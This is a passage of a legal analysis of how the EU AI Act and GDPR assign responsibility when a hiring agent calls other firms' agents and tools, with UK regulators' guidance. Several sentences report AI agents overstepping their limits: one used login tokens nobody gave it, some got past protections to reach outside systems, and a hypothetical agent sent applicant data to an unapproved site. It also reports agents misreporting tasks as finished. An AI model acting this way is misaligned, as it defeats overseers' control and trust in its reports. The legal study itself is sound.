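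The guidelines that would matter most for agents seem to be further off. In a footnote to the May draft, the Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, a plan reported the previous December in MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The Commission's list of promised documents, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes a set on substantial modification. Neither set appears to have been published. There is some time left, since the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026.

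### The roles in the hiring example

A is the deployer of the hiring agent because it chose the product, decides which vacancy to use it for, and acts on the results.

B is the provider because it built the agent and sells it under its own name. The agent is high-risk. As Freshfields summarises the draft, the recruitment category covers everything from finding candidates to signing a contract, including assessing, filtering and ranking candidates. The agent is still high-risk if a recruiter approves the shortlist. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final one.

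B also operates the software, but that alone does not make it a deployer, because paragraph 12 gives little weight to technical control. The answer could change with the way B sells its service, even if the software were identical. If A emailed B a job description and received five names, with no say in how B found them, B would resemble the advertising agency and would be the deployer of its own agent.

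C is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has no role in relation to the hiring agent, which B built and named. B is unlikely to become a model provider as well if it trains C's model further on hiring data. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a practical guide, explains that the Commission set relatively high compute-based thresholds for such modifications and expects few firms to cross them. Under the May draft, C could itself be the provider of a high-risk system if it also sold a finished assistant and advertised it for every kind of office work, including hiring.

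E is probably neither provider nor deployer. Its connector fetches files and makes no inferences, so it is unlikely to be an AI system at all. Railway was in much the same position in the PocketOS case. But Article 25(4) covers firms that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system, and requires a written agreement between them and the provider. It exempts those who make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exemption clearly covers the programmers who published the connector's code. It may not cover E, because E supplies B with a running service as well as code that anyone can download.

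D built the background-check agent and offers it under its own name, so D is that agent's provider. If D markets the agent to employers, it is very likely high-risk. A report of a conviction directly informs the decision about an applicant, so the exception for separable components does not fit. If the agent also scores how trustworthy the applicant is, that is profiling, which rules out the exemption altogether. It remains unclear who deploys D's agent.

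### Whether A also deploys D's agent

The argument that A counts as a deployer begins with purpose. A asked for background checks on particular people for a particular job, and its decisions depend on the results. Paragraph 12 treats the use of outputs as part of the manner of use and does not require technical control. A hiring agent that recruits other agents could well be a "decentralised workflow".

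Although A never chose D by name, an agent is not a legal person, so one of the firms must be responsible for its selection of D. If a company were less responsible for a choice made by software than for one made by an employee, it could avoid the role of deployer by giving its agents more freedom, which would reward the least careful customers. The single-system rule also supports treating A as the deployer, because if the two agents form one system and A deploys that system, then A deploys D's part of it.

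However, authority includes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system, and A did not decide to deploy D's agent. A may not have known that an AI system would do the checks, since D could have employed clerks. A therefore resembles the client who commissions an advertisement and has no say in how the agency uses AI. The A2A protocol strengthens the comparison, because D alone decides which model, tools and sources its agent uses. The single-system argument is also weaker than it seems. The Commission limits that rule to classification. If the rule also assigned roles, A would become the deployer of every further agent that D's agent called.

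The comparison with an advertising client is imperfect, because A's request triggers each run of D's agent and concerns a named person whose details A supplied. B's software has also read in D's Agent Card that the service is an agent, so at least one party on the customer's side knows it is using AI, if a program's knowledge counts.

On balance, D is the better candidate when it sells finished reports, because it decided to use its agent for this work and controls how the agent does it. The answer would change if D gave its customers real control. If A could set how close a name match must be before D's agent reports it, A would be deciding how to use the system. The same would be true of B if it fixed that setting for all its customers. Article 3(4) does not limit a system to one deployer, so D could share the role with either of them.

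A is still responsible for the rejection because it is the deployer of the hiring agent, which rejected the applicant based on D's report. A would avoid only the separate duties of deploying D's agent.

This reading is weaker when D is outside the EU. Under the Commission's Article 50 guidelines, a foreign deployer would have transparency duties only if it foresees that its output will reach the EU. A Texas firm that receives a name and a date of birth from software may not know that the applicant lives in Lyon. If the same approach applied to background checks, D's agent would have no deployer within the Act's reach, and the case for treating A as a deployer would be much stronger.

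With those reservations, the roles are as follows:

| Firm | Role for the hiring agent | Role for D's agent | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deployer | Probably none | A becomes a provider if it rebrands the hiring agent, gives it a new purpose or connects an agent that B did not plan for |
| B | Provider | Probably none | B becomes a deployer of D's agent if it controls how that agent works |
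| C | None, but provider of the model | None | C may become the provider of a high-risk system if it markets its own assistant for hiring |
| D | Supplier of a component | Provider, and probably deployer | Customers share the deployer role if D lets them control its agent |
| E | Supplier of a tool | None | E may become a provider if its connector starts to use AI to match or assess applicants |

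### A private person's agent

Suppose a parent asks a personal assistant agent to find a babysitter, and the assistant calls D's agent for a background check. The parent is using the assistant for a personal non-professional activity, so Article 3(4) excludes the parent from being a deployer. The company that sells the assistant is still its provider, as the Commission confirms in paragraph 20 of the Article 50 guidelines. The company does not become the deployer in the parent's place, because the parent still decides what the assistant is for. Article 3(4) does not assign the role to anyone else, so the assistant has no deployer.

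Whether D's agent has a deployer depends on the dispute about A. If whoever sends the request is the deployer, D's agent has no deployer either, because the request came from a private person. If D deploys its own agent, the babysitter has the same protection on this point as the applicant for the payroll job. That is another reason to prefer the second view, because D's agent does the same work in both cases and a false report of a conviction harms a babysitter as much as a payroll applicant.

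Under paragraph 19, the exclusion covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional, and anything that brings a person regular economic benefit counts as professional. A landlord who uses an assistant to vet tenants for several flats would therefore be a deployer, as would a freelance tutor who uses one to deal with clients. If the parent later uses the same assistant to answer emails on behalf of an employer, the employer is the deployer for that task. One agent can therefore have a deployer for some tasks and none for others, and a firm like D may be unable to tell which kind of request it has received.

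Read literally, Article 25 could even make the parent the provider of a high-risk AI system. If the assistant's provider has clearly excluded recruitment from its intended purpose, a parent who uses it to choose a babysitter has arguably changed that purpose and made the system high-risk. Article 25(1) applies to any "other third-party", and the Act's exemption for personal use covers only the obligations of deployers. A court would more likely hold that giving an assistant an unusual task does not modify its intended purpose. But the same reasoning would help an employer whose staff use a general assistant to rank applicants, so a court would need another reason to treat the two differently.

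## What the EU AI Act requires when an agent uses other firms' tools

In the hiring example, employer A is the deployer of the hiring agent and vendor B is its provider. Firm D probably both provides and deploys its own background-check agent. Some of the duties that come with these roles are hard to perform when the step that goes wrong happens on another firm's servers.

### When the duties apply

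The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, which includes recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

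Recital 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) blames the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties will apply whether or not the standards help with agents. In April, Nannini and colleagues found that the draft standards did not cover agents that delegate to other agents or discover new tools while running.

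If B's agent rejected the applicant today, A would have no duties under Article 26, which lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do. A would still have to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that the Omnibus softened. If the rejection happened in January 2028, all the duties below would apply.

### Instructions and human oversight

Under Article 26, A must take appropriate measures to use the hiring agent according to B's instructions, and must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A can read those instructions and train its recruiter without knowing anything about D.

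A problem arises when the instructions require something the product does not allow. B's manual might require employers to verify every adverse background report. A can do that only if the agent shows the recruiter the report before dropping the applicant. In the hiring example, the agent drops the applicant first, so A cannot follow the manual.

That is mainly B's failure. Article 14 requires B to design the agent so that a person can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. A stop button on B's agent might not stop D's, because A2A does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. This matters less than it seems, because D's report does not harm the applicant until B's agent acts on it, and the step that nobody can reverse is the rejection email.

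*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent in real time and halt or undo what it does. The best reply is that a person does not need to follow every step. Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring oversight proportionate to each action's risk, with human confirmation before any irreversible action that would otherwise leave an unacceptable risk. They suggest suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, B's agent could hold the one rejection based on a conviction and continue with the other applications.

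The recruiter would then see D's report, but perhaps not enough of it to judge. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. A recruiter is in that position if they must confirm a rejection based on the words "fraud conviction found", with no court, case number or date of birth. B can fix this only if D supplies those details.

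Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers don't have to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic. B's instructions must describe the oversight measures, and A must follow the instructions. Article 26(3) also lets deployers organise their own resources to implement the measures the provider indicates, which presupposes that they implement them.

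More broadly, they object that the Act requires little of deployers, who may have the most control over an agent in use. This describes PocketOS well, since it decided which files its coding agent could read, but it describes A less well, since A controls only what B has given it a setting for. Heavier duties on A would therefore achieve little unless B also had to supply the controls.

### Monitoring and incidents

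A must monitor the agent according to B's instructions. If A has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, A must inform B and the national market surveillance authority, and suspend use. After a serious incident, A must immediately inform B, then the authority.

A sees only five names and perhaps a count of rejections, which wouldn't show a single false conviction. A would also find it hard to detect a pattern from its own vacancies, such as D's agent regularly confusing people with common surnames. B is better placed to notice because it serves many employers. Article 72 requires B to monitor its product after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, but Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act gives B no way to compel cooperation from a tool supplier found at run time.

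A also cannot suspend the background checks alone unless B has provided a switch for them. Otherwise, it has to suspend the whole hiring agent. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a deployer's monitoring duty is only as demanding as the provider's instructions. This is true, but if B's instructions ask for too little, B risks breaching its own duty to make effective oversight possible.

It is unclear whether one wrongful rejection is a serious incident. The Act's definition includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a false conviction might qualify, especially if the errors fall mostly on one ethnic group. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers report incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, which is difficult when several firms' components interact. But under Article 73 a reasonable likelihood of a link is also enough, and most incidents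 must be reported within 15 days at the latest. B would have to report even if it did not yet know whether C, D or E had caused the error.

Article 26 does not require A to tell D. If D's matching is faulty, applicants to other employers stay exposed until B or an authority contacts D. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the Commission's AI Office or another central body pool the information the Act already generates. Reports from several employers would then point to D even if each one looked like an isolated mistake.

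### What A must tell people

*Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. Job applicants are not yet workers, but Article 26(11) separately requires A to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

Under Article 86, an applicant whom the decision significantly affects can also ask A to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Here the main element is the conviction, which A can cite only if B passes on D's report. If A does cite it, the applicant can point out the mistake at once. This may be the easiest check in the chain, although it comes after the rejection.

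A does not have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 mainly requires this assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the article for leaving out private employers.

### Who must keep the logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. The Act sets out minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so B has considerable freedom over what its hiring agent records.

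Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, may change the period. Both articles cover only logs under the firm's own control, and in the hiring example that condition leaves A with very little:

| Firm | What it can record about the applicant | Duty under the Act to keep it |
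|---|---|---|
| A | The recruiter's request, the shortlist and the original application | Six months or more, but only for logs that A controls |
| B | Calls to the model and tools, D's report, and the ranking | Six months or more, as provider |
| C | The text that its model received and returned | None for individual requests |
| D | The sources its agent consulted and how it matched the name | Six months or more, if its agent is high-risk |
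| E | The request for application 118 and the file it returned | None, because the connector is probably not an AI system |

If B hosts everything, A could comply while holding almost no logs. Article 13 helps a little, since B's instructions must describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. A would do better to require log exports in its contract with B. It may also want the logs kept for more than six months, because an applicant who learns of the false conviction after eight months may find that every firm has lawfully deleted its records.

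Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 12 requires a provider to reconstruct why an agent took each action, and that the popular agent frameworks LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen do not produce adequate records. The first claim goes further than Article 12, which requires records of relevant events and does not mention reasons. A log showing that B's agent received a report of a conviction and then removed the applicant would give A's regulator most of what it needs, even without an account of the model's reasoning.

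Their stronger point is that a log that repeats the agent's own account is unreliable, because in tests they cite, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. B can avoid this problem for its own tools, because its software makes the calls and can record them directly. For D's work, B has only the finished report. D has its own logs, but Articles 12 and 19 do not give B access to them.

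### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4) of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplied items, so lab C is now expressly covered.

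A useful agreement between B and D would state how close a name match must be before D reports it, how often D's agent is wrong, how much notice D gives of changes, and when B can see D's logs. The European Commission's text of the article allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for such contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough for the suppliers of agents' tools, who are often neither model providers nor system providers and so have few other obligations. That criticism applies to E but not to D, which is very likely itself the provider of a high-risk system.

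#### A tool that the agent discovers while running

Suppose supplier D joins a registry in the morning and B's agent selects it that afternoon. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 25(4) fails here because it depends on a contract that cannot exist when an agent picks a supplier nobody knew about during the conformity assessment.

B could arrange for the registry's operator to admit only firms that have signed B's standard terms, and could set its own software to call only those firms. Nannini and colleagues treat selection from a documented catalogue as ordinary behaviour if the provider tested and assessed it in advance. An agent might also accept a supplier's online terms by itself, and the Act does not rule out treating this as a written agreement. But standard terms that D wrote for all its customers are unlikely to give B the information and access that the article requires.

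Article 25(4) contains no exception for suppliers that an agent finds by itself. On a strict reading, a high-risk agent therefore may not use a supplier until the agreement is in place. The article would then prohibit open-ended discovery, whereas Nannini and colleagues see a gap. That is sensible for background checks, but it cannot be right for everything. If D's agent reads a court's public website, the court has arguably supplied a service, and no court will sign a contract with every firm whose software visits its site. The Commission will have to distinguish suppliers from mere sources of information.

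#### E's hosted open-source connector

The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) clearly covers the programmers who published the connector's code, but whether it covers E, which runs that code as a service, is less certain.

E's best argument is that the exemption mentions services as well as tools. If anyone can use E's server for free, and the code behind it is open, the exemption may apply. But an open-source licence gives people rights to copy and change software, not a guarantee that a server will keep running or return the right file. Under Recital 103 of the Act, components provided for a price, or monetised through related services, should also not benefit from the open-source exceptions. If B pays E for hosting, E probably needs a written agreement with B.

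B could more simply run the open-source connector on its own servers. It would then hold the connector's logs, decide when to update it, and have no supplier to sign a contract with. But B alone would be responsible for noticing when the connector returns the wrong date of birth.

### Help for a firm that becomes the provider

A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying it, needs information that only the original provider has. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one. Since the Omnibus, the article has specified that this includes providing, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets.

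If A's engineers connected a background-check agent that B had not planned for, A might become the provider of the modified system. B would then have to give A this help.

The original provider can opt out of this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. B cannot opt out because its hiring agent is already high-risk, but the vendor of a general office assistant can. If that vendor consistently excludes recruitment and A uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, A may take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the documents it needs to perform them.

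This is fair to a vendor that gave a clear warning, and it encourages employers to buy products designed for hiring. It is harsher where nobody decided to use the assistant for recruitment, such as when an agent clears an inbox and ranks the job applications it finds there. The wording is also careless. Under the article, the whole paragraph does not apply after an opt-out. The same paragraph releases the original provider from its role, so on a literal reading a vendor that opts out of helping would also remain a provider. The legislators probably did not intend this, because the rest of the sentence refers only to cooperation and documentation.

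### What model companies owe

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give information to firms that build AI systems on those models. The information must enable these firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and to comply with their own duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

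C must give this information to B, and to D if D's agent also runs on C's model. C doesn't have to give it to A, which has to rely on B's instructions. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes used login tokens nobody had given it, which is the kind of limitation the maker of a coding agent needs to know about.

Gardhouse and colleagues find the duty too vague. A model company could describe strong general performance, add a few broad caveats, and give B little help in overseeing a hiring agent. They also see few ways for B to demand more, though some exist. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories agree to answer downstream firms' requests for necessary additional information, normally within 14 days. B can also complain to the AI Office, and Article 25(4) now entitles it to a written agreement with C. A small vendor may still have little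 influence over what a large lab puts in that agreement.

C has never seen its model combined with B's prompts, E's connector and D's reports, so C's documents cannot describe how the model will behave in that combination. Nannini and colleagues stress that B's duty to manage risks extends beyond what C discloses. B therefore has to test the combination itself.

Article 53 exempts developers of open-source models from this information duty unless the model poses systemic risk, but the open-source exemption in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models. A lab that publishes a model for anyone to download might therefore have to make a written agreement with B, even if it has never heard of B.

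### Testing an agent whose behaviour changes

Before B sells its agent, it must show that the agent meets the Act's requirements. Nannini and colleagues explain why this is difficult. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With ten tools and six steps, that is up to a million paths, before counting variations in the model's answers. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace does not meet the Act's requirements and cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They wrote before the Omnibus, under which these requirements apply to hiring agents from December 2027.

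Gardhouse and colleagues start from the same problem but conclude instead that the Act is a poor fit, because it assumes that a regulator can trace risks to one product, assess them at one moment and assign them to a fixed set of firms.

B can avoid testing a million paths if it makes most of them harmless. Nannini and colleagues, like PocketOS's founder, recommend enforcing limits in the software around the model. If B's software cannot send a rejection based on a conviction until a person approves it, it matters much less how many ways the agent might reach that rejection. Nannini and colleagues also recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with the version the provider assessed.

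These measures work for the parts B controls. B can keep using one version of C's model for as long as C offers it, but it cannot stop D from changing its agent. B can use the written agreement to require D to give notice of changes to the agent, and it can rerun its tests with sample applicants whose records it already knows. If D refuses to give notice, B would do better to use another supplier.

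### Saying that an agent is an AI, and for whom it acts

Article 50(1) already requires B and D, as providers, to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission says in paragraph 31 of its guidelines that agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If B cannot predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

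The duty to name the person behind the agent is useful, but its legal basis is weak. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, and the guidelines are not binding. B could argue that saying "I am an AI assistant" is enough.

Whether the rejection email needs a disclosure depends on how B's agent handles correspondence. Under paragraph 30, interaction means information or actions can pass both ways. If the agent reads and answers replies, it should say that it is an AI acting for A. The case for disclosure is weaker if the email accepts no replies. No disclosure is needed if a recruiter properly reviews the message and sends it as the applicant's main contact, but the possibility of human review is not enough to remove the duty. From December 2027, A can combine this notice with the one it must give under Article 26(11).

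Paragraph 31 also covers agents that reach people through other agents. Suppose D's agent writes to the applicant to ask for a previous address. The agent should say that it is an AI, but which firm it should name is less clear. D runs the agent, B's software placed the request, and A is the only firm the applicant knows. Naming A would help the applicant most, but D's agent can do so only if B's agent passed on A's name.

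Paragraph 30 excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems if their outputs are not intended to reach a person. The request from B's agent to D's seems to fall under this exclusion, although the recruiter might later read the report. Even then, D would probably owe no disclosure, because the European Commission distinguishes seeing an AI system's output from interacting directly with the system. D therefore does not have to tell anyone that an AI did the check, even though the false conviction may have entered the process at this step.

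B may have to tell the recruiter that another AI system produced the background report. Under paragraph 31, agents should also disclose themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, including when they rely on outputs from other AI systems. Read narrowly, this means that B's agent must remind the recruiter that it is an AI, which the recruiter already knows. Telling the recruiter about D's agent would be more useful. B could satisfy both readings with one line beside the shortlist saying that the hiring agent is an AI acting for A and that D's AI agent carried out the background checks.

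## Data protection roles, and regulators' guidance in the UK and Singapore

The AI Act's main duties for hiring agents begin in December 2027, but data protection law already covers the rejected applicant's case. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its rules on roles after leaving the EU. The GDPR's drafters expected chains of companies, and the regulation sets out each company's duties. For example, an employer might send salary data to a payroll bureau that stores them with a cloud provider.

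### Controllers, processors and sub-processors

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, explains these roles further in its Guidelines 07/2020. Only a controller may decide the "essential means": which data to use, about whom, for how long, and which kinds of recipient may see it. A processor may choose technical details such as the software. A company can be a controller without ever holding the data.

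Article 28 requires a processor to have a contract with the controller and to act only on documented instructions. Before it brings in another processor, usually called a sub-processor, it needs the controller's written authorisation. The controller can authorise one named firm or give a general authorisation. Under a general authorisation, the processor must tell the controller about each change early enough for the controller to object. The sub-processor takes on the same data protection obligations by contract. If it fails to meet them, the first processor is fully liable to the controller.

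Article 26 covers joint controllers, who determine purposes and means together. They must agree who performs which duties, but people can exercise their rights against any of them, whatever they agree. Joint control can cover only part of the processing. In its 2019 *Fashion ID* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was a joint controller for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

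### Who controls the applicants' data

Employer A is the controller for its recruitment because it decided to fill the payroll job and chose whose data to use and what to do with the results. Vendor B is A's processor while its agent follows A's instructions. If B also uses the applications to improve its product, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Lab C and firm E are sub-processors, because C's model reads the applications and E's connector fetches them.

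Firm D's role is harder to classify. D chooses its own sources, decides how close a name match must be, and may keep its own database. It would be a processor if it only searched the sources A specifies and then deleted the data. The European Data Protection Board describes a similar case, in which a recruitment firm searches both the applications an employer has received and the firm's own collection of CVs. The Board treats the two companies as joint controllers for finding candidates, although they never formally decided anything together. The recruitment firm is the sole controller for its database, and the employer is the sole controller for the hiring that follows. By analogy, A and D would be joint controllers for the check.

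| Firm | Role in data protection law | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A | Controller | Deployer of the hiring agent |
| B | Processor, and controller for any use of its own | Provider of the hiring agent |
| C | Sub-processor | Provider of the model |
| D | Probably joint controller with A for the check, and sole controller of its own database | Provider and probably deployer of the background-check agent |
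| E | Sub-processor | Supplier of a tool |

These roles give the applicant a way to trace the false conviction. Under Article 15, the applicant can ask A what data it holds about them and who received it, and A normally has a month to reply. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person who asks is generally entitled to the recipients' identities, not just their categories. The applicant can then ask D to correct its record under Article 16. This only works if A can find out from B which background-check agent B used.

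A also has to establish that it may run the check at all. Article 10 restricts the processing of data on criminal convictions to official authorities and to cases that EU or national law permits. A can therefore check a payroll clerk's criminal record only if the law permits it, even if an agent is able to order the check.

### When the agent uses a tool nobody authorised

Suppose D's agent is slow to answer, and B's agent finds a people-search website in a public directory. B's agent sends the site the applicant's name, date of birth and home address. Neither A nor B has heard of the site, which keeps whatever its customers type in.

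If the site counts as a processor, B has broken Article 28 by using it without authorisation or a contract. A general authorisation would not help, because A had no chance to object before B disclosed the data. If the site is a controller because it keeps the data for its own purposes, the rule on sub-processors does not apply, but B still needed an instruction from A to disclose anything. The recruiter asked for background checks, but that request can hardly be read as permission to give a home address to any website.

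Under Article 28(10), a processor that itself determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The choice of what kinds of recipient may see the data is one of the essential means, and B built software that could send applicants' details to an address that was not on any approved list. B would therefore have only a weak argument that it determined nothing on the grounds that the purpose was still A's background check and no employee chose the site. In Reed and colleagues' terms, data protection law allows a processor's agent some solution autonomy, but not over what kinds of recipient may see the data.

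Whether A can be fined for the disclosure depends on what it had allowed. In December 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian Covid-19 app, the Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does on its behalf, unless the processor acted for its own purposes, processed the data in a way incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set, or did so in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be thought to have consented. A has a good defence if its contract limited B to named suppliers, but mostly loses that defence if it had switched on a setting that let the agent use any tool it found. Either way, a regulator could still ask whether A should have chosen B, because Article 28 requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

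The disclosure is probably also a personal data breach. B must then tell A without undue delay, and A must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. B can report the breach only if it notices a new address in its agent's calls. That requires logs, which themselves contain applicants' data. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. One approach they suggest is setting different retention rules for routine data and for evidence a regulator may need.

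Preventing the disclosure is easier than allocating blame for it. The closed registry that would help B meet the AI Act's rule on written agreements would also work here, if B notified A before adding a supplier. The law firm Lewis Silkin's commentary *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) compares agents to employees who should receive data on a need-to-know basis. Under that approach, an agent that did not need the home address would not have had it to send.

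### Where A holds one role without the other

The controller test resembles the AI Act's "authority" test for deployers because both depend mostly on who makes the decisions and little on who operates the software. But the controller test concerns the processing of personal data, while the AI Act's test concerns the use of an AI system, so a company can meet one test without meeting the other.

If A hires a recruitment agency and lets the agency choose the software, A is not a deployer, but it is still a controller because it decides that the agency should assess these people for this job. The same is probably true of the background check. A is probably not the deployer of D's agent, but it decided that somebody should check the applicants and what the results would be used for. The applicant can therefore hold A to a controller's duties for the check even if A did not know that an AI performed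 it.

A can be a deployer without being a controller if it uses an agent that handles no personal data, for example to compare software prices. The same can happen when A does the work for someone else. If A were a recruitment agency that chose its own AI hiring agent but screened applicants strictly on a client's instructions, A would be the agent's deployer and the client's processor, and the client would be the controller.

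A parent who asks an assistant to vet a babysitter is not a deployer under the AI Act, and the GDPR does not apply to the parent either, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. But according to Recital 18, the GDPR does apply to companies that provide the means for such activity. D is a controller when it keeps a database of convictions, whoever asks for the check, so the babysitter can demand a correction from D even if D's agent has no deployer under the AI Act.

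### The UK Information Commissioner's Office on agents

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now the Information Commission, wrote in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (January 2026) that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agentic AI that they "develop, deploy or integrate". That covers B and D as developers, A because it deploys the hiring agent, and B again because it integrates C's model and E's connector. No firm can avoid responsibility by blaming the software, but this statement does not specify how the firms should divide the compliance work.

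The ICO's list of new risks from agents begins with the difficulty of determining who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI key takeaways for organisations* attributes this difficulty to the layers of processing that arise when an agent combines several tools and APIs. According to *New ICO tech futures report on agentic AI*, a summary by the trade association techUK, the roles become harder to tell apart when different companies supply parts of one system.

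Two other risks on the ICO's list are directly relevant to the roles. First, organisations may define purposes too broadly so that an agent can take on open-ended tasks. The controller is the party that determines the purpose, so a purpose as vague as "help with HR" makes it hard to tell whether an agent is carrying out A's decision or B's software is making a new one. Second, agents may process more personal information than their task needs. The ICO also considers a system poorly implemented if it has no way to control further sharing of information, as in the people-search example.

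The report does not have the force of guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. Neely (2026), a governance adviser in Sydney, reports in the post *AI agents* that on 8 October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code. The ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents reportedly got past protections and reached outside systems. The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has not found any of the four organisations in breach.

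The announcement also covered the models that agents run on. According to Neely, the ICO acknowledged that current methods of training foundation models make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and it has raised the limits of the law with the government. So even if A's instructions were perfect, A could still depend on a model whose own compliance is unsettled.

### Four UK regulators and one joint statement

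The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Its March paper, *The future of agentic AI*, includes fragmented accountability among seven risk areas, according to ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), written for accountants. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says that most agents in use at the time were assistants or handled bounded workflows, and that agents that coordinate long tasks with little human approval were still largely theoretical.

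The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together. On 16 November the regulators sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring these products to market. Because the regulators are relying on existing law, who is responsible still depends on which regulator's law applies.

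#### Consumer law

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) gives the clearest rule. A business is responsible for its AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should tell customers about the agent if knowing might affect their decisions, check that its supplier has trained it to comply with consumer law, monitor its results with a person in the loop, and fix problems quickly. A company that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance is not legally binding, although the underlying law is.

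This rule suits a chain with one business facing the customer. One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refund requests. Suppose it checks with a courier's agent whether a parcel has come back, and the courier's agent wrongly reports that it hasn't. If the shop then refuses the refund, it is responsible to the customer and can pursue the courier separately. *When AI Acts*, from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, observes that a supplier contract can shift the cost, but the business remains liable to the regulator.

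The rule does little for the rejected payroll applicant, who is seeking a job and is not buying anything from A.

In March, the CMA placed responsibility on the business that used an agent with its customers. Its November statement on Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in the UK on 24 November, instead makes the agent's supplier responsible for understanding and acting on its risks (CMA, 2026). The supplier must let people control what the agent can access and how much it does alone, and its terms "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". Meta made its terms fairer after discussions with the CMA. Both positions are sensible, but both can apply to the same purchase when the customer and the business each use an agent.

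#### Financial services

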